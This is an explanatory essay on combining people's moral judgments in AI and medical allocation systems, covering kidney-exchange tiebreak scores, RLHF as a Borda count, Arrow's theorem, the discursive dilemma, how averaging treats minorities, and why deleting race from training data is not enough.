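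The researchers first asked 100 people which attributes of patients a policy for allocating kidneys should and shouldn't consider. They used the most popular answers to create eight imaginary patients, who were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily before their diagnosis, and either had skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. Then 289 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, each chose between the two patients in all 28 possible pairs, which gave 8,092 comparisons.

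Freedman and colleagues pooled the participants' answers and fitted a single Bradley-Terry model, a close relative of the Thurstone-Mosteller model, rather than fitting a model to each person. The Bradley-Terry model gives each patient type *i* a score $p_i$, and the probability that a random participant chooses *i* over *j* is $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$.

| Patient type | How often people chose this type | Score |
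|---|---|---|
| 30, drinks rarely, no other major illness | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30, drinks rarely, past cancer | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30, drinks heavily, no other major illness | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70, drinks rarely, no other major illness | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30, drinks heavily, past cancer | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70, drinks rarely, past cancer | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70, drinks heavily, no other major illness | 24% | 0.011 |
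| 70, drinks heavily, past cancer | 6% | 0.003 |

Even as a tiebreaker, the scores greatly changed which patients were matched. In simulations of five years of matching, the ordinary algorithm and the adapted one each matched about 62% of patients. The ordinary algorithm treated all eight types alike, but the adapted one matched the highest-scoring type nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring type. Almost all of the effect was on pairs who were already hard to match because of their blood types, such as pairs with a type O patient. Freedman and colleagues present this as a proof of concept and don't recommend using the scores in a real exchange.

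Noothigattu and colleagues object to treating such scores as measures of benefit, because a score depends on how often people choose one patient over another, not on how much stronger they think that patient's claim is. If people choose a young patient over an old one 90% of the time, the young patient's score will be nine times as high, but that doesn't make saving the young patient nine times as valuable. Everyone who chose the young patient might think that patient has only a slightly better claim.

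Freedman and colleagues make much the same point about their own top two types, whose scores differ by a factor of more than four. So they tried weights that kept the order but fell in equal steps from 1 to 0.993, and the simulated matches hardly changed. In principle, the sizes of the weights can matter even in a tie. If the choice is between saving the top and bottom types or the second and third, the first pair has the higher total under the original scores (1.00 against 0.34), while the second pair has a slightly higher total under the evenly spaced ones (1.997 against 1.993). But such cases evidently made little difference overall.

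The objection would be much more serious if the scores decided how many people got a transplant. The lower seven scores add up to only 0.48, so an algorithm that maximised the total score would save one patient of the top type instead of seven patients, one of each other type. The survey's respondents never endorsed that choice, because they were not asked to weigh one patient against several. For this reason, Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to break ties.

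A version of the objection also applies to the car, because its weights come from choice probabilities and the averaging step adds up their sizes across voters. The method would have to change to use only the order of the options, as the kidney tiebreaker nearly does, because it has to weigh Voter 3's 1.4 against the others' 0.3 and 0.2.

### The voting rule inside a language model

The kidney system held a vote, although nobody had picked a voting rule and Noothigattu and colleagues write that no voting takes place in it. The scores in the table put the types in exactly the same order as the number of times people chose each one. When people compare every pair equally often, the best-fitting scores have to predict the right total number of wins for each type, so a type with more wins must get a higher score. Ranking options by their total wins is a voting rule called the Borda count.

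The same thing happens on a much larger scale in language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters choose the better of two responses to a prompt. A reward model learns to give each response a score that predicts their choices, usually with the Bradley-Terry formula, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce responses with high scores. Raters' choices often mix taste, judgments of quality and moral judgment, and the reward model merges these into one score.

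Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that when raters disagree, this training ranks responses by Borda count. In the notation of Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, the Borda score of a response *y* is the probability that a random rater prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative *y′*:

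$$\text{Borda}(y)=\mathbb E_{y'}\big[P(y\succ y')\big]$$

One response then gets a higher reward than another exactly when its Borda score is higher. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda scoring tends to favour responses most people find acceptable over ones a narrower majority strongly supports. They also report the classic complaint that it rewards blandness.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people. Two prefer red to green and green to blue, and three prefer blue to red and red to green. Across all their pairwise comparisons, red wins seven, blue six and green two, so standard RLHF would favour red, even though three of the five like blue best. If nobody had been asked about green, which no one ranks first, blue would have beaten red by three to two.

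Developers can change the rule unintentionally by tidying their data. If they replace each set of ratings with the majority's answer before training, blue beats both other colours and comes first. Halpern and colleagues point out that many prominent systems do take a majority vote before fitting the reward model, and that this turns the Borda count into the Copeland rule.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how this tidying works at the chip company NVIDIA. Three to five people rate each pair of responses on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. The researchers keep the three ratings that agree most, discard the pair if even those are more than two points apart, and average and round the rest. If five people answer 2, 2, 1, −2 and −3, the result is 2, and the two negative ratings have no effect. The researchers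 don't train the reward model on pairs that end up at zero. This excludes every pair on which the three remaining raters favoured different responses, because any mixed trio that passes the filter rounds to zero. Wang and colleagues reason that large disagreements suggest an overly subjective task or raters who missed something. This is sensible for computer code, but it would also remove many of the moral questions on which people really differ.

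Other datasets have only one rating for most comparisons. *ResponseRank* (2025) imitates this by training on one randomly chosen rating per comparison from a dataset that has four. If raters split three to one, training uses the dissenter's answer a quarter of the time, so the size of the majority still affects the reward over many similar comparisons. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that RLHF follows majorities when a single rater labels each comparison. But the majority on each comparison is then one person, so the proof is less reassuring than it sounds.

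All these equivalences are somewhat idealised. The Borda result assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely adjustable score for every response, whereas a real reward model uses the same parameters to score every response, including those nobody has rated. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model that takes a weighted sum of features can rank one response above another even though every rater prefers the other. Because the model has to fit all the comparisons at once, it may get a unanimous one wrong to fit the rest. Noothigattu and colleagues' method avoids this failure, because if every voter's fitted weights favour an option, the averaged weights must favour it too. Researchers are still working out which requirements like this one such reward models can meet, most recently in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026).

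Some newer methods make the voting rule a deliberate choice. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) presents training objectives that each correspond to a different classical voting rule. Nash learning from human feedback trains a model whose responses raters would prefer at least half the time over those of any rival model, without giving each response a single score. This amounts to a voting rule called maximal lotteries. With the five people and three colours, it would always answer blue, because blue beats each of the others. If no option beat all the rest, it would choose among several at random.

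*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) instead trains a small group of reward models whose votes match the split among raters, so if 70% of people prefer one response, about 70% of the group's votes should go to it. This preserves the disagreement that averaging would remove, but developers must then decide what to do with it. Halpern and colleagues list options including showing the user more than one answer, writing a consensus statement, picking one of the models at random, or using the model that best fits the user's stated preference.

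## Does the way of combining judgments change the verdict, and who loses?

Three members of a hospital committee each rank three patients, Ada, Ben and Cy, for the next kidney:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Ada | Ben | Cy |
| Member 2 | Ben | Cy | Ada |
| Member 3 | Cy | Ada | Ben |

Members 1 and 3 prefer Ada to Ben, Members 1 and 2 prefer Ben to Cy, and Members 2 and 3 prefer Cy to Ada. So whichever patient gets the kidney, two of the three members would have preferred to give it to the same other patient. This is a voting cycle, or Condorcet's paradox, named after the same Condorcet as the jury theorem.

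If the chair compares the patients two at a time, the order of the votes decides the winner. If she starts with Ada against Ben, Ada wins but then loses to Cy, who gets the kidney. Starting with Ben against Cy gives it to Ada, and starting with Cy against Ada gives it to Ben. A program that compared patients in order of record number would choose just as arbitrarily, probably without anyone noticing.

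Seth Baum discusses one possible solution, asking how strongly people hold their views. If Members 1 and 2 only slightly prefer Ben to Cy, while Member 3 feels strongly about Cy, then Cy might be the best choice. But the hospital would need a way to compare how strongly different members feel. Baum adds that some people hold "protected" values, which they refuse to trade against anything. If one member thinks it is always wrong to pass over the sickest patient, and another thinks it is always wrong to pass over whoever has waited longest, both views have infinite strength. The hospital could cap the strength it assigns to any view, but that would misrepresent what both members believe.

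### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble isn't confined to majority voting. Suppose that at least two people rank at least three options, and we want a rule that turns their rankings into one group ranking. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) applies his theorem to AI. In its standard form, the theorem has four conditions:

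- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- The group ranking covers all the options and has no cycles.
- If everyone ranks A above B, the group does too.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of C.

Arrow showed that only a dictatorship meets all four conditions. In a dictatorship, one person's preference for any option over another always becomes the group's, whatever everyone else thinks.

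*Learning How to Vote with Principles* (2024) concludes from this that no AI system can treat all its users and human supervisors equally, which goes too far. The Borda count treats all voters equally, since swapping two people's ballots never changes the result. The theorem doesn't rule it out because it breaks the last condition. In the earlier example of five people ranking three colours, red beat blue under the Borda count, but blue would have won if nobody had asked about green. So a designer can treat everyone equally but has to give up something else, usually independence from other options. Whoever writes the list of options then has some control over the result. For example, adding a patient whom nobody ranks first could change which of the other two gets the kidney.

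With only two patients, a simple majority vote meets all the conditions, so the problem doesn't arise. The theorem also covers only rules based on rankings, whereas the system that averages voters' weights uses numbers. Fioravanti and colleagues say that their extension of this system avoids many impossibility results. That is true only because its votes come from the summary model's imaginary population, where majorities can't form a cycle even if the real voters' majorities do.

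### Should a committee vote on reasons or on verdicts?

The committee now has to decide whether to lower the priority of a man who used to drink heavily. All three members agree that it should do so only if his drinking caused his disease and self-caused disease lowers a patient's priority. They vote as follows:

| | Did his drinking cause the disease? | Does self-caused disease lower priority? | Should his priority be lower? |
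|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every member of a group can be consistent while the majority accepts two reasons and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The philosophers List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts, where a majority of judges may find that there was a valid contract, and a majority that the defendant broke it, yet a majority find that he isn't liable.

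If the committee votes on verdicts, the man keeps his place, but the committee can't give a reason that most of its members accept. If it votes on the reasons and derives the verdict from the results, he loses his place although two of the three members think he should keep it. List and Pettit describe an even worse case. Three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the device works and that the cost is bearable, but each worker rejects a different one of these claims, so a vote on reasons would make them buy the device even though all three oppose it.

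Unanimous opposition should probably settle the matter when people are spending their own money, but the kidney committee owes the patient an explanation. Voting on reasons provides one, and it lets the hospital send the medical question to doctors and the moral one to the public. However, members can manipulate this kind of vote. If Member 2 pretends to doubt that drinking caused the disease, the man keeps his place, which is what she wanted.

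List and Pettit prove that no procedure avoids the dilemma altogether. Every procedure fails at least one of four conditions: accepting any combination of consistent individual judgments, treating all members alike, treating all questions alike, and always returning a complete and consistent set of answers. Their companion paper, *Aggregating sets of judgments: two impossibility results compared*, explains that this theorem and Arrow's are related, but neither is a trivial consequence of the other.

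Voting on reasons does not treat all questions alike, so the members must first agree on which questions count as reasons, and they may disagree. A member who is certain that the man should keep his place could start from that and conclude that self-caused disease doesn't matter. Another option is to require a larger majority. With three questions, a threshold of more than two thirds guarantees consistent answers, but a committee of three would then have to be unanimous, and this one would decide nothing.

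### How much does a minority lose under averaging?

The averaging system for self-driving cars resembles a vote on reasons, since it combines the weights people give to features and derives the verdict from the result. Feffer and colleagues work out what this does to a minority. They assume two groups, with everyone in a group having the same weights. The minority is a share α of the population. We can draw each group's weights as an arrow of length 1, with $\theta_D$ for the minority and $\theta_A$ for the majority. The machine's arrow points in the direction of the weighted average:

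$$\theta_C\ \propto\ (1-\alpha)\,\theta_A+\alpha\,\theta_D$$

Given two options *x* and *y*, a group prefers *x* if $\theta\cdot(x-y)$ is positive, which means the difference *x* − *y* points within 90 degrees of the group's arrow. If differences are equally likely to point in every direction, two groups whose arrows are φ degrees apart disagree about a fraction φ/180 of all pairs. They disagree about half the pairs at 90 degrees and all of them at 180.

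The machine's arrow lies between the two groups' arrows, at some angle ψ from the majority's. Whenever the machine disagrees with the majority, it agrees with the minority, and this happens in ψ/180 of all pairs. Dividing by the fraction of pairs in dispute gives

$$\text{minority's share of disputes}=\frac{\psi}{\varphi},\qquad \tan\psi=\frac{\alpha\sin\varphi}{1-\alpha+\alpha\cos\varphi}$$

For a 30% minority at 90 degrees, tan ψ is 0.3/0.7, so ψ is 23.2 degrees and the minority wins 23.2/90, or about 26%, of disputes. Other angles give these results:

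| Angle between the groups | Disputed cases per 1,000 | Disputes the 30% minority wins | Minority's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 333 | 94 | 28% |
| 90° | 500 | 129 | 26% |
| 120° | 667 | 140 | 21% |
| 150° | 833 | 105 | 12.5% |
| 170° | 944 | 41 | 4% |

The minority's share falls as the groups move apart, because the opposing parts of their arrows cancel and what remains points mostly in the majority's direction. The minority would do even worse if the public voted on each case separately, since the majority would win every dispute. Feffer and colleagues object that averaging gives the minority less than its 30%, but they don't claim that voting would give it more.

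Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, measured the angles between real people's judgments in three datasets. The average angle was 21 degrees between countries in the Moral Machine data, 57 degrees between 404 participants in a kidney study, and 62 degrees between 19 participants in the food donation project. In the two-group model, a 30% minority would win between 28% and 30% of disputes at those average angles, close to its share of the population. But the country figures hide disagreement within each country, and some pairs of kidney participants were as much as 147 degrees apart.

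Researchers still use averaging. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) scales each stakeholder's weights to the same length and then averages them, and it mentions fairer or less manipulable rules as alternatives. Its method allows no negative weights, so no two stakeholders' weights can be more than 90 degrees apart. The restriction happens to rule out the worst rows of the table, but it also means nobody can count a feature against a patient if someone else counts it in the patient's favour.

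### What if people exaggerate?

So far everyone has reported their weights honestly. Suppose the groups are 90 degrees apart and the majority reports an arrow tilted 25 degrees further away from the minority's. The average then matches the majority's true arrow, and the share of disputes the minority wins drops from 26% to zero. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always make the average match its true arrow, whatever the minority reports.

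They then look for a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, which here means a pair of reports that neither group could improve on by changing its own. If the machine's weights differed from the majority's true ones, the majority could do better by changing its report. So in any such equilibrium the majority wins every dispute. An equilibrium exists only if

$$\varphi<180^\circ-\arcsin\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)$$

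which for a 30% minority means an angle below about 155 degrees. Beyond that, one group or the other always has a reason to change its report again.

This result shows what people could gain by exaggerating, but not how many would do it. Moral Machine visitors had little to gain, and they chose between pairs of outcomes rather than reporting weights. Patients' organisations would have much more reason to exaggerate if a poll decided who got kidneys. They wouldn't need any mathematics, because a voter who mildly favours younger patients can choose the younger one every time. Feffer and colleagues also argue informally that the members of a group needn't conspire, because each only needs to know how large the groups are and which way the average points.

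### Alternatives to averaging

Here is how some other rules would treat a minority that is 150 degrees from the majority, if everyone is honest:

| Rule | Disputes won by a 30% minority | Disputes won by a 1% minority |
|---|---|---|
| Average the weights | 12.5% | 0.2% |
| Take the median of each weight | 0% | 0% |
| Average the angles | 30% | 1% |
| Follow a randomly chosen person | 30% on average | 1% on average |
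| Help whichever group agrees least with the machine | 50% | 50% |

Medians are attractive because one extreme answer can't move them much. If each weight is set to the voters' median, no individual can gain by lying. But when more than half of the voters share the same weights, the median is always theirs. The minority then loses every dispute even if everybody is honest, the same result it gets from averaging when everybody exaggerates.

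Baharav and colleagues propose the angular mean, which minimises the average squared angle to the voters' arrows. With two groups, this puts the machine's arrow 30% of the way from the majority to a 30% minority, so the minority wins 30% of disputes. With more groups, they prove only that each group agrees with the machine on at least its share of all pairs, including undisputed ones, again assuming that differences between options are equally likely to point in any direction. A voter who is one of 404 is therefore guaranteed agreement on only a quarter of one percent of pairs, while a coin toss would match her judgment on half. Ordinary averaging failed even this weaker test when they kept only the two features that most divided the kidney participants. The angular mean passed, but it doesn't stop exaggeration. With the groups 90 degrees apart, the majority could win every dispute by tilting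 its report by 39 degrees, compared with 25 under ordinary averaging.

Following a randomly chosen person removes the incentive to lie, because your answers matter only if you are chosen, and then you want them to be accurate. It also gives each group its proportional share on average. Feffer and colleagues report the usual objections that it leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone but one person. If the hospital draws one person to set its whole policy, the minority gets everything or nothing. Drawing a new person for each kidney evens out the shares, but two patients with identical records may then get different answers.

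In *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023) describe methods that spread wins among voters over time without a lottery. In one method, the supporters of each decision share its price, so voters who have paid for few decisions have more left to spend on the next one. They tested such methods on Moral Machine dilemmas that divided countries, treating each country as a voter. Satisfaction was much more equal than under ordinary voting. A single model trained on equal numbers of answers from every country did no better than ordinary voting and picked the same option 84% of the time. However, under a proportional method, a patient's chances could depend on which voters had won last week, which would be hard to explain to them. Voters can also gain by misreporting their views under any such method.

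Another approach is to protect whichever group does worst. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) contrasts this with adding up everyone's satisfaction, which can let a small group with very strong views dominate the total. But protecting the worst-off can also give a small group too much influence. In the two-group model, the machine would stop exactly halfway, so a group making up 1% of the population would win half of all disputes. The rule also rewards people for seeming dissatisfied.

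People might instead talk until they disagree less. Feffer and colleagues recommend discussion alongside voting, and *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study about kidney allocation, suggests building group models through something like a citizens' assembly. It found that discussion revealed parts of people's reasoning that surveys usually miss, and warns that a combined model can't represent people if the individual models are wrong. Gabriel adds that democratic discussion can make principles legitimate, because people have actively endorsed them. Discussion may also lead a group to agree on what the main issue is. List and Pettit show that majority voting gives consistent answers if an odd number of people can be lined up so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no.

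Discussion takes time, so people can use it to set a hospital's policy but not to decide an urgent case. Seth Baum also doubts that groups reason better than individuals, because groups are prone to groupthink and favour their own members. If people still disagree after the discussion, somebody has to choose a rule for combining their judgments. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes an AI mediator that predicts how each participant would rank several draft statements, then combines the rankings to pick one. The designers could make that last step amplify minority voices, but they would still need some way to combine the rankings.

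### A system that combines reasons

In *Are You the A-hole?*, Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues (2026) tried combining reasons instead of votes. They used a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. The forum's official verdict comes from the most upvoted comment. For 600 controversial posts, a language model read the comments and recorded whether each commenter said the poster had caused harm, intended harm, shown empathy or apologised. It also rated how well argued and how biased each comment was. A logic solver then found the set of answers that overrode the least total weight of commenters' judgments, and fixed rules turned those answers into a verdict.

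The system changed the forum's verdict on 372 posts (62%), mostly from excusing the poster to blaming them. On a sample of 50 posts, its verdicts matched those of human reviewers 86% of the time. Munir and colleagues treat this only as a consistency check and acknowledge that their reviewers were few and fairly similar to each other.

The method is closer to voting than it sounds. Nothing in the solver's problem links the four questions, so each gets the answer with more weight behind it. This is List and Pettit's vote on reasons, with unequal votes. A language model rates the comments, and a comment with top ratings counts 25 times as much as one with the lowest. If the model gives sound arguments low ratings because they reflect an unfamiliar moral outlook, the people who hold that outlook lose most of their influence. The designers also wrote the rules that lead from reasons to verdicts,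 including one that an apology never excuses intentional harm. In the kidney case, that would be like the programmers deciding that self-caused disease lowers priority, then letting the committee vote on whether drinking caused the disease.

### Is it unfair to lose?

A defender of majority rule could reply that every vote has losers, and that losing isn't unfair if the procedure counted everyone equally. That seems right about a single vote. Winning 26% of disputes instead of 30% also doesn't seem like a serious injustice.

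The reply is weaker when the same people lose every time. Chandak and colleagues give the example of a fixed group of 51% that always votes together and so makes every decision. In ordinary politics, the other 49% could try to change minds, or trade their support on one issue for help on another. They can't do either with a machine that applies the same weights to thousands of cases until the next poll. A hospital could reduce the problem by tracking which voters keep losing and repeating the poll regularly.

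Whether the losing group should get a proportional share depends on why the hospital is asking people. If it treats votes as evidence of the right answer, letting a 30% minority decide 30% of disputes means knowingly choosing the answer less likely to be right in those cases. Proportional shares make more sense if the hospital wants to be fair to people who will go on disagreeing. Even then, some views shouldn't get a share. If 5% of voters wanted to allocate kidneys by race, fairness wouldn't require the hospital to do that in one dispute out of twenty.

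The people who are outvoted may also not be the patients who miss out on a kidney. For example, voters who want to give older patients an equal chance might mostly be young and healthy. If they are outvoted, an older patient stays on dialysis, and that patient may never have had a vote.

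## Which features may a moral verdict depend on?

If a hospital lets people vote on how to allocate kidneys but refuses to count votes based on race, it has decided that race shouldn't affect who gets one. Few people would object to that, but some voters will also favour patients who are young, who rarely drank or who have children, and the hospital must decide whether to count those votes too.

A morally relevant feature is a property of a case that may properly affect the verdict on it. A judgment has an illegitimate bias when a feature or habit of thought affects it but should not. Statistics can show that a surgeon tends to choose younger patients, but deciding whether this is a bias or a sound moral judgment requires a separate test.

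### Three tests for an illegitimate bias

One test of whether a feature may influence a moral verdict is whether people would disown its influence themselves. A surgeon who learned he had been favouring good-looking patients would probably be embarrassed and want to stop. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg point out that most people reject judgments that rest on prejudice or favouritism, and criticise them in others, even when they overlook them in themselves. A machine that removes the influence of looks therefore applies the surgeon's own standard. But the test doesn't rule out race for a surgeon who sincerely believes that white patients deserve kidneys more, because he wouldn't disown its influence.

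Another test is whether an impartial observer would ignore the feature. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg take this from the "ideal observer" tradition in moral philosophy, which holds, very roughly, that we are justified in thinking an act wrong if an informed, rational and impartial observer would disapprove of it. An observer who objected to killing a bald man, but not to killing a similar man with hair, would be arbitrary. The racist surgeon fails the test because an impartial observer would ignore race.

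Age is a harder case, because an impartial observer might reasonably treat it in either of two ways. She might ignore it, since an old patient can want to live as much as a young one. Or she might accept the "fair innings" argument that everyone is entitled to a certain span of life, so people who haven't had theirs should come first. That wouldn't favour one group over another in the way racism does, because everybody who lives long enough is young and then old. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg accept that a theory of this kind needs a list of relevant features, but they get theirs mainly by asking people, so in practice their second test depends on the first.

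The third test is whether a law or an established principle forbids the influence. In April 2020, when hospitals feared running out of ventilators, the British Medical Association published guidance against allocating them by age or disability, according to Chan, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2022) in *Which features of patients are morally relevant in ventilator triage?* A tired doctor can apply such a rule, and it doesn't depend on what most people think. But rules conflict on whether age is an illegitimate bias. According to *Attitudes, knowledge, and preferences of the Israeli public*, Israel's official point system for donor organs gives a 30-year-old 2.9 points and a 45-year-old 1.4. When researchers described those two patients to members of the Israeli public, 71.5% had no preference between them.

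### Artificial Improved Democracy

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's method, which produces the surgeon's model, relies mostly on people disowning their own biases. They call it Artificial Improved Democracy, because it starts from opinion surveys and then tries to correct common errors in the answers. It works like this:

1. Ask the public and medical staff which features of patients should influence who gets a kidney, and which should not.
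2. Edit the answers by merging duplicates and clarifying vague ones. Add features that ethicists consider relevant and that participants may have forgotten.
3. Show the edited list to new participants, and sort the features into those that people see as relevant, those they see as irrelevant, and those they dispute.
4. Describe pairs of patients in which the features conflict, and ask who should get the kidney.
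5. Fit a model to each participant's choices.

The designers would then also correct for ignorance and confusion, which raises separate problems.

For the fourth step, *AI Methods in Bioethics* (Skorburg, Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer 2020) gives the example of two patients, a 34-year-old with two dependents who has three alcoholic drinks a day and a 46-year-old with one dependent who has never drunk alcohol. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg think people are worse at saying how much each feature should weigh than at naming the features, which is a reason not to ask them for the weights directly. Participants on the researchers' website could also choose to flip a coin, which shows when they see no significant difference between two patients.

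Ten yes-or-no features produce 1,024 types of patient and more than half a million pairs to compare. Nobody can judge them all, so the designers have to pick the most informative pairs. The features also interact. Having five children may count in a patient's favour, but not if he has a conviction for child abuse. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* found in interviews that people value the same feature to different degrees, which is a reason to give each person a separate model.

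Policymakers have used something like the fourth step. The American organ transplant network, OPTN (2022), had 431 people from the transplant community compare kidney patients' attributes two at a time, and combined their answers into weights for its kidney committee to discuss.

The filtering happens when the two surveys disagree. If people consistently say that race or religion shouldn't count, but their choices in particular cases depend on it, Skorburg and colleagues would change the model to ignore that feature.

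### What people put on each list

In Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's preliminary kidney surveys, almost everyone thought that urgency, waiting time and the chance of a successful transplant should matter, along with age, current health, life expectancy and quality of life afterwards. Most also wanted to count smoking and the abuse of alcohol or drugs, both before and after diagnosis. The vast majority wanted to ignore patients' religion, politics, race, gender and sexual orientation, as well as how rich they were and whether they depended on government support. Respondents disagreed about mental health, criminal records, and children or elderly relatives who depend on the patient.

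Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg give no percentages. Freedman and colleagues did publish counts from their survey of 100 people, each of whom named four features to count and four to leave out:

| Feature | Ought to count | Ought not to count |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 |
| Health behaviour, such as diet and drug use | 53 | 5 |
| General health | 44 | 9 |
| Dependents | 18 | 5 |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 |
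| Expected future life | 8 | 1 |
| Contribution to society | 7 | 3 |
| Attitude | 6 | 0 |

Race isn't in the table because the researchers dropped every feature that more people wanted to leave out than to include. The count for age is probably too high, since the instructions used age as an example. The count for criminal records is very small. An earlier thesis on the same survey, *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Incorporate Human Values* (Freedman, 2017), says that 69% of respondents wanted to include criminal records, but this seems to mean nine of the 13 people who mentioned them.

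Chan and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, give more detailed figures on who should get a ventilator. When 525 people in the UK named features that doctors should not consider, 56% mentioned race, 45% gender and 41% economic status. A second group of 505 people then rated 30 features, and more than 75% said that being female or in a minority race should count neither for nor against a patient.

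The second survey shows why the testing step is useful. Only 3% of the first group named pregnancy as relevant, but 86% of the second group said it should count in a patient's favour. In the first group, 81% named age as something doctors should consider, but only 21% of the second group thought being older should count against a patient, and the average rating slightly favoured older patients. Anyone who had read only the first list could easily have programmed the machine to favour younger patients, the opposite of what people wanted.

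Criminal records appear on all three lists, depending on the survey. Participants asked about kidneys disagreed about whether they should count. In the ventilator survey, a violent crime counted more heavily against a patient than any other feature, but most people thought a non-violent one shouldn't count. In *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, a British survey of 172 people about livers, most participants thought past crime was irrelevant. These results probably differ because the surveys used different wording and samples, though people may really think that crime matters more for ventilators than for livers. A designer should be wary of treating any one survey's lists as the public's settled view.

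### Why deleting race is not enough

Suppose a hospital accepts that race shouldn't count and deletes it from its records before training a machine on its committee's past decisions. In those decisions, 200 patients, alike in every medical respect, competed for 100 places on a priority list. Half were white and half were black. The northern postal district had 80 white patients and 20 black ones, and the southern district had 20 white patients and 80 black ones. The committee favored white patients, giving places to 60% of them and 40% of the black patients, and ignored where anyone lived.

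The machine has data on each patient's region but not their race. The committee chose 56 of the 100 northern patients (48 white and 8 black) and only 44 of the 100 southern ones (12 white and 32 black), so the machine gives northern patients a higher score. If it ranks a similar group of patients and fills the list from the top, all 100 places go to northern patients.

| Who decides | White patients who get a place | Black patients who get a place |
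|---|---|---|
| The committee | 60% | 40% |
| A machine that sees race and postal code | 100% | 0% |
| A machine that sees only postal code | 80% | 20% |
| A machine that learns from both, then treats everyone as the same race | 50% | 50% |

Deleting race made the machine less biased, but its gap between white and black patients is still three times the committee's. The machine has turned a small difference in scores into a strict rule.

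The hospital could delete postal codes as well, but patients' names or first languages might then stand in for race. A postal code can also be relevant, because a kidney deteriorates on a long journey. A better repair, shown in the last row of the table, needs the race data. A machine that learns from both race and postal code gives postal code no weight, because the committee's choices depended only on race. The hospital then has the machine score every patient as if they were all of the same race. Everyone gets the same score, and the hospital can fill the list by lottery.

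The part of the system that chooses patients can ignore race, but an audit of its choices still requires data on race. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest comparing the chances of black and white patients "other features being equal", which is impossible without knowing each patient's race.

The auditor also has to decide which other features to hold equal when comparing patients. In the example, every northern patient got a place and no southern patient did, whatever their race. An auditor who compared black and white patients only within the same district would find no gap. To find the bias, she must first decide that living in the north shouldn't help anyone.

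This is more difficult when the stand-in is medically useful. *Who should be prioritized for renal transplantation?* reports that British patients from ethnic minorities, unlike other patients, did not favour giving kidneys to the closest tissue match. Tissue types vary between ethnic groups, so if most donors are white, a rule that favours close matches tends to favour white patients. But closely matched kidneys tend to last longer, so ignoring the match would waste some of the benefit of scarce kidneys. Similarly, women live longer than men on average, so a machine that favours patients with a longer life expectancy will tend to favour women, even if it has no data on anyone's sex. A hospital can't resolve this with a survey in which people reject sex as a criterion and approve of life expectancy.

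### The Moral Machine and the German rule

The largest dataset on how personal features influence moral judgments comes from the Moral Machine website, described in *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018). The website collected 39.61 million decisions from over 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors saw dilemmas in sessions of 13, with two on each of six features (the characters' sex, age, fitness, social status, species and number) and one that was completely random. The website also randomly varied whether the car had to swerve, whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. This let the researchers estimate how much each feature changed people's choices while the others varied.

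Participants most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than the probability of sparing older ones, so participants spared the young about three times in four. They also tended to spare women over men and people of higher social status over those of lower status.

About 493,000 participants gave their age, sex, income and other details. None of these reversed any preference, so men also tended to spare women, and people with lower incomes also tended to spare characters of higher status.

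The strength of the preferences varied between countries. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian and Islamic countries, and much stronger in a mostly Latin American group. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) lists scores from the project's website, which run from 0 for the country with the weakest preference to 1 for the strongest. For sparing the young, Mexico scores 0.68, the United States 0.63, Japan 0.28 and China 0.10. Because the scores are relative, people in a low-scoring country may still have preferred to spare the young. Participants in countries with more economic inequality showed a stronger preference for sparing people of high status. Awad and colleagues suggest that living with inequality may shape people's moral views, or that egalitarian norms may reduce both inequality and the preference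 for high status.

The participants chose to visit the website, so they aren't a representative sample of their countries. Awad and colleagues think the participants probably resemble the internet users most interested in self-driving cars, and advise policymakers not to treat the results as conclusive evidence of what society wants.

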